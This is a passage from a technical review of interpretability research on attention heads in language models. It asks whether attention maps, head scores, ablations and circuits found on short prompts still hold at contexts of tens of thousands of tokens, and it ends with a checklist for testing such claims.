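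The specificity tests are more convincing. The same ablation barely affected arithmetic or questions the models could answer from memory, such as which country Paris is in. On ordinary needle tests, performance fell in five of the six models, though more slowly than on NoLiMa, so LOCOS also finds heads used for literal retrieval. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B also cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires facts from several paragraphs. MuSiQue results were mixed in the other model families. In both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1, ablating the heads with the highest copy scores did more damage than ablating the LOCOS heads.

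### Where the methods disagree

LOCOS counts only a head's direct effect on the logit. If a head finds the right passage and a later head turns it into an answer, LOCOS credits the later head. Heads near the output should therefore score higher, and in Qwen3-8B the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. In the same model, according to *DySCO*, the query-focused retrieval heads of Zhang and colleagues are in layers 17 to 20. A plausible explanation is that the middle heads locate the passage and the late heads write the answer. If so, both sets of heads retrieve, but an attention map is better suited to identifying the middle heads.

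Gema and colleagues also patched single heads in two models, and most of the ten heads with the strongest effects in each model were again in the upper layers. But only two of those ten were among the top ten LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the LOCOS heads matter as a group, but that a high LOCOS score doesn't show that the model depends on that head. Backup heads could explain this.

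None of these experiments tests the effect of a long context, since the prompts ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Dispersion lowers a LOCOS score, as it does any other measure of attention mass, because $\phi_{ij}$ contains the attention weight.

### A census of 1,024 heads

A label such as "previous-token head" also suggests that a head does one thing. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) tested this on all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations by where the source token lies. These include attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 back, to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and to content words at least 65 tokens back.

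Oskin counted attention to sinks separately and found that it made up 60% of the total. Oskin argues that this attention "is not a read", meaning that the head isn't collecting information from the sink. When Oskin moved a head's sink attention to the latest 64 tokens, spread evenly, the model performed worse than with the head switched off. This supports the view of the sink as an off switch, although Oskin reports this result for only two of the model's 32 layers.

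However, the definition of a sink is broad, covering the start token, the first 64 positions, every line break, and any token that takes more than 5% of the attention in a passage. Some of that attention may well be reading. For example, the aggregation head that Bick and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B retrieves its answer from line breaks, and this census would count all of that attention as sink attention. Oskin also found that early in the model, the start token and the first line break have running states 600 to 700 times as large as the typical token's, while the running states of later line breaks look ordinary. The claim that sink attention is not a read is therefore much safer for the start token and first line break than for the other sinks.

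With sinks excluded, the median head's most common operation accounts for only 23% of its attention. If that head gives the average 60% to sinks, the operation accounts for about 9% of its total attention. Oskin rates just one head as nearly pure and 1,005 as diffuse. The most common operation was attending to distant content words for 490 heads, to the previous token for 214, and to tokens 17 to 64 back for 208. Those 214 could plausibly be called previous-token heads, but the label would leave out most of a typical one's attention.

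Two features of the census may make heads look more mixed than they are. The shares are averages over 102,400 queries, so a head that performs one operation at each token but four over a chapter would look as mixed as one that performs all four at every token. The operations are also narrow, so broad labels such as "local" fit more heads than specific ones do. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local, while 674 still combined local reading with attention to distant words.

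The amount of attention is not a reliable measure of usefulness either. Just over half of non-sink attention goes to the current token and the 64 before it. But when Oskin turned the main operations into simple rules for predicting the next token, the local ones added almost nothing to a forecast based on word counts. The useful rule, which came from 16 heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word, was to copy whatever followed that occurrence. Local attention may still be essential for building up the current token's state, which this test doesn't measure. But ranking operations by attention would put the most predictive one near the bottom, since copying from earlier occurrences accounts for only 2.5% of non-sink attention across the model.

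The census also covers only one passage length, 2,048 tokens. It counts a word as distant if it is at least 65 tokens back, so dispersion alone should make attending to distant words the main operation of more heads in a longer text, as with the local share.

### A faint needle at 128,000 tokens

A small weight on a map can also be misleading. In the made-up needle test from the section on attention weights, the needle scores 8 higher than every other token, but its weight is only 0.023 because the rest is spread across the other tokens in a 128,000-token text. On a color scale from 0 to 1, the needle would be almost invisible, and a reader could easily conclude that the head had stopped attending to it.

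The head's output, though, is a sum of value vectors, and the background values may largely cancel out. Assume that all values have length 1 and that the background values are independent with a mean of zero. Each background token has a weight of about $0.977/n$, where $n$ is 128,000. For independent vectors with zero mean, the expected squared length of the sum is the sum of the squared lengths, so the background's typical size is

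$$\sqrt{n \left(\frac{0.977}{n}\right)^2} = \frac{0.977}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.0027$$

The needle contributes 0.023, about eight times as much as the background. In long texts its weight shrinks almost as $1/n$, but its advantage over the background shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. At a million tokens its weight is 0.003, and it still contributes three times as much as the background.

This depends heavily on the values being independent. Suppose instead that any two background values have a correlation of $\rho$, so that their dot product averages $\rho$. There are about $n^2$ pairs, and their contributions no longer cancel. The background's typical size becomes

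$$0.977\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \rho}$$

A correlation of 0.0005 makes the background as large as the needle. At 0.01, the background is about 0.098, more than four times the needle's size, and adding more text hardly reduces it. Values in real models probably correlate more than 0.01, since the words of one document share a topic and a style.

A large background doesn't necessarily hide the needle. If the correlated part is the same in every text, it acts as a constant that later layers can learn to ignore. It does more harm if it changes from text to text or points towards a different answer, as it would when many sentences in the haystack resemble the needle. The harm depends on how much of the background lies in the direction that affects the answer. LOCOS measures a version of this by projecting each token's contribution onto $u_y$. The attention map would look the same in all of these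 cases.

The needle's contribution falls from 0.75 at 1,000 tokens to 0.023. Whatever the background does, the outputs of all the other heads can outweigh a contribution this small, so a clear signal within one head doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Predicting correct answers from maps alone

Attention maps contain information about a model's success. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model, AP-MAE, to fill in hidden parts of attention maps from three StarCoder2 models (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters) as they completed Java code. The researchers had to take the logarithm of the attention weights first, because otherwise the few tokens with the most attention swamped the rest.

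For each head, they grouped similar maps into clusters. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a code completion was correct, using only the cluster that each head's map belonged to. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 55% to 60% on identifiers and on true-or-false and text values, and just over 70% on predicting the end of a line in the largest model.

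This evidence is only predictive, and it is fairly weak for most tasks. The classifier may partly detect code that is easy to complete, since a file's layout affects both its attention maps and how hard it is to complete. Comparing the classifier with one based on the model's confidence in its own output would show whether the maps improve prediction beyond what that confidence provides.

Katzy and colleagues then ran a causal test. They ranked heads by how strongly their patterns influenced the classifier, switched off the top-ranked ones, and re-ran 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect completions. The largest gain was for line endings in the largest model, where the number of correct completions rose by 271, or 13.6% of the total. The largest gain for text values was 112. Switching off too many of the top-ranked heads made accuracy collapse, whereas switching off random heads reduced it gradually.

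The heads that stand out on the maps therefore do affect the output. But removing a few heads whose patterns were associated with correct answers improved accuracy, and so did removing a few whose patterns were associated with wrong ones. If a pattern associated with correct answers meant that the head was helping, removing the head should have lowered accuracy. The maps helped to find influential heads but did not show what those heads contribute. The gains would be smaller in normal use if the model is usually right, because there would be fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose.

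All of these inputs were exactly 256 tokens long, which Katzy and colleagues mention as a limitation. They describe the method as a way to find heads that deserve closer study, not as an explanation of what the heads do.

### Using retrieval heads as a pointer

*DySCO* provides causal evidence at much longer lengths. Each time the model generates a token, the method averages the attention of a few query-focused retrieval heads and selects the tokens that together receive at least 95% of it, up to 8,192 tokens. It then adds $\ln \beta$ to the scores of those tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by $\beta$ before normalization. With $\beta = 2$, the faint needle's weight would rise from 0.023 to a little over 0.04.

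At 128,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on checking claims against whole books. These gains are relative to YaRN alone, which the model needs to handle that length. The model also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, a test of finding one conversation among many similar ones, but that result is weaker evidence because the researchers had used MRCR to choose the method's settings.

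Any change to attention might produce part of the gain, so they repeated the experiment with random heads as the pointer, and with a set of tokens kept fixed throughout the answer.

| Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Path task, 16,000 tokens | Multiple choice on long texts, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| Random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Fixed tokens | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |
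| Retrieval heads, updated at each step | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |

Random heads produced almost half of the improvement on LongBench v2 but hardly any on the path task. In the path task, the model gets a long list of links and has to follow a route from one point to another. It must find one exact link at each step, so a rough indication of where to look is of little use.

The path task also resembles the faint needle. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%, and the retrieval heads' attention to the correct link also fell sharply. But at most steps these heads still ranked that link in the top 5%, so its rank held up much better than its attention weight. The top 5% is a generous standard, since the correct link could be 50th in a list of 1,000. Boosting the selected tokens raised accuracy on full paths of this length from 21% to 33%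 for the larger Qwen3-32B, but only from 1% to 2% for Qwen3-8B.

The experiment shows that the model benefits from attending to the text that retrieval heads' maps highlight. It doesn't show that these heads carry the answer, because the boost applies to every head and the others may account for most of the benefit. The ablation by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence that they carry it, because masking the query-focused heads made needle retrieval fail.

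### Matching the claim to the evidence

Attention maps are enough to show where a head attends, provided that they cover enough queries and the context length is stated, but claims about the head's effect require its value vectors or an intervention.

| Claim about a head | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It usually attends to the previous token in 8,000-token texts | Maps for many queries at that length |
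| It picks out the needle | Maps that compare the needle with other text, and the real question with an unrelated one |
| It ranks the needle as highly at 128,000 tokens as at 8,000 | Maps at both lengths, with the same question |
| It is idle on this query | Each weight multiplied by the size of what the head writes from that token |
| It directly raises the right answer's logit | A value-weighted score such as LOCOS |
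| The model needs it | Ablation or patching, compared with random heads from the same layers |
| It has lost its role in a longer text | The same ablation at both lengths |

An attention map can also show that a head takes almost nothing from a position. A token's contribution can't be larger than its weight times the size of what the head writes from it, so the contribution is negligible when the weight is close enough to zero. The head may still get the token's information from another position if an earlier head moved it there. The faint needle also shows that what counts as "close enough to zero" depends on the size of the background's combined output, which can be small even when its combined weight is large.

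The main argument for starting with maps or value-weighted scores anyway is that they take less computation. Gema and colleagues estimate that patching every head takes roughly 100 times as much computation as one LOCOS pass, and long prompts increase the computation for each run. A researcher could use one of these scores to choose which heads to patch. But eight of the ten heads that mattered most in their patching test on Qwen3-8B were missing from the LOCOS top ten, so the shortlist should be much longer than the number of heads the researcher expects to find. It should also include some low-scoring heads, to estimate how many important heads the score misses.

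## Do explanations found on short prompts hold on long ones?

Most behaviours require several heads, so researchers often explain them with circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components, mainly attention heads and feed-forward networks, that together produce a behaviour. Its edges are the connections that carry information from one component to another. Much circuit research uses very short prompts. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) notes that many recent interpretability studies leave contexts of more than 100 tokens to future work.

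### Why a circuit can fail in a longer text

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John", so the name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

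GPT-2 small can't process more than 1,024 tokens, so suppose a newer model with a longer context has the same circuit. If a name-mover head gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention in a 20-token prompt and all the other tokens have equal scores, then the score for "Mary" before softmax is 3.35 higher than theirs. With the same gap at 20,000 tokens, "Mary" gets only 0.0014 of the attention. Keeping it at 0.6 would take a gap of 10.3. The gap may even shrink, because it depends on the output of the S-inhibition heads, whose attention also spreads out. Dispersion can therefore harm a circuit more than it harms a single head.

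A 20,000-token story probably also mentions other people, so a rule that drops repeated names may leave several candidates. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes another way added tokens could matter. A head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B. On short prompts without an A, it would look like a head that simply attends to B. In a longer text that contains an A, it would attend to A instead, so its role would seem to change even though it was following the same rule.

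The model may also use additional heads on long prompts. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched ten models for small subgraphs that reproduce the full model's prediction on texts of about 40 words. The subgraph tended to be larger when the model was less certain about the next token. If a long text makes the model less certain, a circuit found on a short prompt would probably be incomplete for that text.

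The last problem is that a head's contribution to a circuit may depend on token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticises existing methods for assuming that heads contribute equally at every position. Results from one-sentence prompts, in which the names are always a few tokens apart, give little reason to expect that the same heads can find a name 15,000 tokens back.

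### The John and Mary circuit with eight extra words

The closest direct test of a whole circuit is now mostly of historical interest. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed GPT-2 small's prompt so that both names appeared more than once. One version added "Mary was happy." before John gives the drink, and another also added "Mary sat on a bench." The rule of dropping repeated names should fail on both versions.

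They measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on 200 prompts of each kind, for the full model and for the original circuit alone.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Three words added | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Eight words added | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model's probability of choosing "Mary" over "John" falls from about 97% to 77%. The circuit's preference hardly weakens, so on the longest prompt the circuit does far better than the model it is supposed to explain.

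When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original components again. The edges overlapped by 92% with three words added and by 85% with eight, and the only new edges came from the added tokens. Most heads in the isolated circuit also kept nearly the same attention to their main token. This is good evidence that the heads mostly keep their functions when the prompt changes slightly.

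However, the circuit scored high because of how researchers test circuits. To run a circuit on its own, they replace everything outside it with average values. The original circuit had a path from only one token, the second "John", to the heads that detect repetition. This replacement therefore removed the information that "Mary" was also repeated, and the circuit could suppress only "John". In the full model, one S-inhibition head splits its attention between the two repeated names.

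This problem would probably be worse on a long prompt. If the circuit found on short prompts were run alone on a 20,000-token text, averages would replace nearly all of the text's influence, including that of any competing names. A high score would then show only that the circuit works when most of the text's influence is removed. Edge overlap, if counted token by token, can also fall on long prompts simply because there are more tokens to read from, even if the heads stay the same.

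### Easy and hard facts in two model families

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares circuits in Pythia, where each head has its own keys and values, with circuits in Qwen2.5, where several heads share them. One test asked the models for facts such as the capital of France. Its easier set contains only facts that all three models in the family know. Venkatesh switched off heads in order of importance and counted how many it took for the model to lose 80% of its accuracy.

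| Model | Heads needed, all facts the model knows | Heads needed, easier facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 |

The most important heads also changed between the sets in the two larger Pythia models, but stayed the same in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh concludes that sharing keys and values makes circuits more concentrated and more stable, which would be encouraging, since many current models do this.

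The counts for Qwen2.5-7B are not fully comparable with Pythia's, because seven heads in Qwen2.5-7B share each set of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts all seven. The two model families also differ in training data and were tested with different prompt formats. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both facts and names is in the first layer. Removing it may damage how the model processes almost any text, in which case its "stability" would be weak evidence about how the model recalls facts. Venkatesh's controls removed heads in other layers, but testing whether the damaged model can still do unrelated tasks would be more informative.

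Neither study tests long prompts. Nainani and colleagues added at most eight words, and Venkatesh varied the difficulty of short questions. But if harder questions alone can change which heads matter in Pythia, a circuit found on one kind of input needs testing on others, including longer ones.

### Single heads from 3,000 to 100,000 tokens

Some researchers have compared individual heads, though not circuits, on much longer texts. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) measured how far back each head in Qwen2.5-7B attends on average, at context lengths from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. The heads that attended furthest back were largely the same across these lengths. Restricting the heads with the simplest query-key geometry, which tend to attend far back, quickly ruined retrieval. This suggests a stable division between local and long-range heads, but an average distance doesn't show what a head reads or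 where its output goes.

Rosser and colleagues got a less reassuring result for receiver heads, which repeatedly attend from later text to the same few passages. In a small reasoning model's written solutions to maths problems, these heads were harder to identify in longer texts, and different heads stood out at different lengths.

Part of this may come from the measure. Rosser and colleagues divide the text into blocks of 32 tokens and look for high kurtosis, meaning that a few blocks receive far more attention than the rest. The maximum kurtosis is roughly the number of blocks, which is about 94 at 3,000 tokens and 313 at 10,000, so heads can change rank as this maximum rises. The solutions may also have differed in content, since a model that writes 10,000 tokens is likely to do more checking and backtracking than one that writes 3,000.

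### A map with 16 billion entries

One practical reason for using short prompts is the size of attention maps. A full map has $n^2$ entries, or about 16 billion per head at 128,000 tokens, though masking later tokens removes almost half of them. At two bytes per entry, the full map takes 33 GB, and the maps of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 33 TB. Rosser and colleagues estimate 3.84 TB for Gemma 3 4B at 100,000 tokens, but their own inputs (34 layers of eight heads, at 20 GB per map) give 5.4 TB.

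A model can run on long texts without storing these maps, because modern software computes attention in small blocks and discards each one after use. Keeping the weights and tracing information through them is harder. Kervadec and colleagues count every link between two tokens in every head as a separate edge, which gives 5,022,103 edges for a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The same count at 128,000 tokens gives about 8 trillion.

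Most of those edges may be unnecessary. In tests by Kervadec and colleagues, about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the predicted probability. But the same share may not be enough for long texts, and even if it were, 0.1% of 8 trillion edges is still 8 billion.

Leaving out positions makes the graph much smaller. Llama-3.1-8B has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and this number doesn't grow with the length of the text. But without positions, the graph can't show whether a head attends to the needle or to a competing sentence, which may change in a long context.

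### Training a model to use fewer links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain a finished model so that its heads use very few links. They give every pair of tokens a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1. The head's result becomes

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit. When the loss is under the limit, the pressure to close gates increases. When the loss is too high, the pressure eases until the model recovers.

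The retrained GPT-2 used 0.22% of its links, and the retrained OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. OLMo largely kept its benchmark performance.

Circuits also became smaller. After retraining, nine heads in GPT-2 were enough to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on a copying task, compared with 61 before. Across the tasks that Draye and colleagues tested, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Analysing which heads carry information between the model's internal features took several minutes per prompt instead of several hours.

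The main drawback is that the researcher is then studying a different model, which may work differently from the original even if its predictions are similar. Training may have moved a task from 61 heads to nine, or it may have revealed nine heads that already mattered in the original. Removing the same nine heads from the original model would help to tell which happened.

The method is also unproven on long texts, since Draye and colleagues trained on sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. If 0.44% of links stayed open at 128,000 tokens, each head would still have tens of millions of them. The gates also don't raise the remaining weights, because the softmax still divides by the scores of all the tokens. A needle with a weight of 0.023 would keep that small weight unless training also changed its score, but closing the other gates would remove the background that can drown it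 out.

### Pruning links without retraining

*Stream* leaves the model's weights alone and searches for the strongest links in each head. Rosser and colleagues adapted the search from a method for speeding up attention:

1. They divide the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, and choose a number $k$ of earlier blocks to keep for each block of queries.
2. For each query block, they split the text into $k$ stretches and halve each one.
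3. They score every half by the largest query-key dot product in its first available block, then keep the best $k$ halves.
4. They repeat the halving and scoring until each remaining stretch is a single block.
5. They run the model with only the surviving links and look for the smallest $k$ at which it still produces two correct tokens in a row.

The time for one search grows roughly as $n\log n$, and memory grows in proportion to $n$. Finding the smallest $k$ takes several runs with different values. The researchers advise leaving the first three layers unpruned because attention is spread more widely there.

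On reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, this removed 97% to 99% of the links, and the masks took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than full maps. On needle tests with Gemma 3 1B, it removed 90% to 96% of links at lengths up to 20,000 tokens, and the link to the needle remained visible.

Two matching tokens are a weak test of fidelity. If an answer begins with a predictable phrase, the pruned model could match both tokens without finding the needle. Rosser and colleagues report that a model that passes usually reproduces its whole output at higher values of $k$, but this doesn't show that the smallest $k$ keeps every important link. The search can also miss a needle because it uses one block to represent a long stretch of text. At some levels of pruning, retrieval failed in texts of more than 8,000 tokens when the needle was near the end. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to using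 the same $k$ for every query, which removes a larger share of the links for later queries.

Rosser and colleagues looked for the links that retrieval needs by comparing a successful run with a failed one. In a 1,000-token needle test, the model succeeded with $k=6$ and failed with $k=3$. The links found only in the successful run showed two apparent routes from the needle to the answer. These routes are only candidates for a causal test, because some of the extra links may be irrelevant and the method ignores feed-forward networks. They make no causal claims for the method.

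### What attribution graphs leave out

Researchers also use attribution graphs to explain a model's prediction on a given prompt. Each node is a feature, a pattern in the model's running state that tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a person's name. Each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. Researchers freeze the attention weights at their values on that prompt so that these contributions can be added together.

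In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph showed a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it didn't show which heads carried the name or why they attended to it.

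A graph with frozen attention weights doesn't show how the model chose which tokens to attend to. This is a serious omission for long contexts, where most of the difficulty is choosing the right token among 20,000. A graph from a short prompt also treats that prompt's attention weights as constants, so it can't be used to predict how they would change in a longer one.

Kamath and colleagues fill part of the gap by decomposing attention scores. The score depends on the running states at two positions, and each state is approximately a sum of feature vectors. If $f$ stands for the features at the current token $i$, and $g$ for those at the source token $j$, the score before scaling is

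$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{f}\sum_{g} (W_Q f)\cdot(W_K g)$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms show which pairs of features make the head attend there. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

In the "Sally" example, some heads responded to a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.

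Decomposing attention scores into feature pairs should help compare short and long prompts, because the formula for a score doesn't include the number of tokens. If the same feature pairs give "Sally" the same score at 20 and 20,000 tokens but its attention weight falls, the head still responds to the same features, and dispersion or a competing token caused the drop. If the score itself falls, the features or the effect of position must have changed.

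But the method doesn't yet explain competition between tokens automatically. Kamath and colleagues have to inspect the scores at other positions by hand, and they leave the effect of position on the "Sally" example to future work. Related methods also explain why a head attends to a token. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies the low-dimensional signals that cause this attention, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the query-key space into interpretable components.

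Explaining individual examples may not give a rule that holds for others. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line. On ordinary text, it also connected the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Based on the attributions, the head seemed to connect the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

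A claim about length could likewise fail just beyond the longest prompt tested. A head with several behaviours could also seem to change role as the text grows, when the longer text merely triggers a different behaviour. Luger and colleagues say heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less, and they would like to see their tool used on long contexts.

### Checking a claim about a head

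Suppose that a researcher identifies 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000-token prompts and claims that they retrieve facts from the context. To find out whether this holds at 64,000 tokens, the researcher can take these steps:

1. Record the lengths used to find the heads, then test at several lengths up to the target, such as 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.
2. Keep the needle, the question and the distance between them fixed. Add neutral filler before the needle, and check that the intact model still answers correctly.
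3. Score heads at each length by their effect on the answer, using patching or ablation. If ablation replaces a head's output with an average, take the average from prompts of the same length, because a head's typical output can change as its attention spreads.
4. Compare the top 20 heads at different lengths, with the overlap between two samples at the same length as the baseline. Two random sets would share only 0.4 heads on average.
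5. Switch off the original 20 heads at 64,000 tokens, and compare the damage with that from random heads in the same layers.

The researcher should also run a circuit alone at the target length and compare its performance with the full model's. A circuit that performs much better than the model is as much a warning as one that performs worse.

None of these steps requires a full attention map. Patching and ablation change a head's output, and the memory needed to store that output grows in proportion to the length of the text. Scoring all 1,024 heads individually at 64,000 tokens is still slow, but the last step requires running only the intact model, the model without the 20 heads, and a few random controls. A researcher who can run only one test on long prompts should choose this last step.
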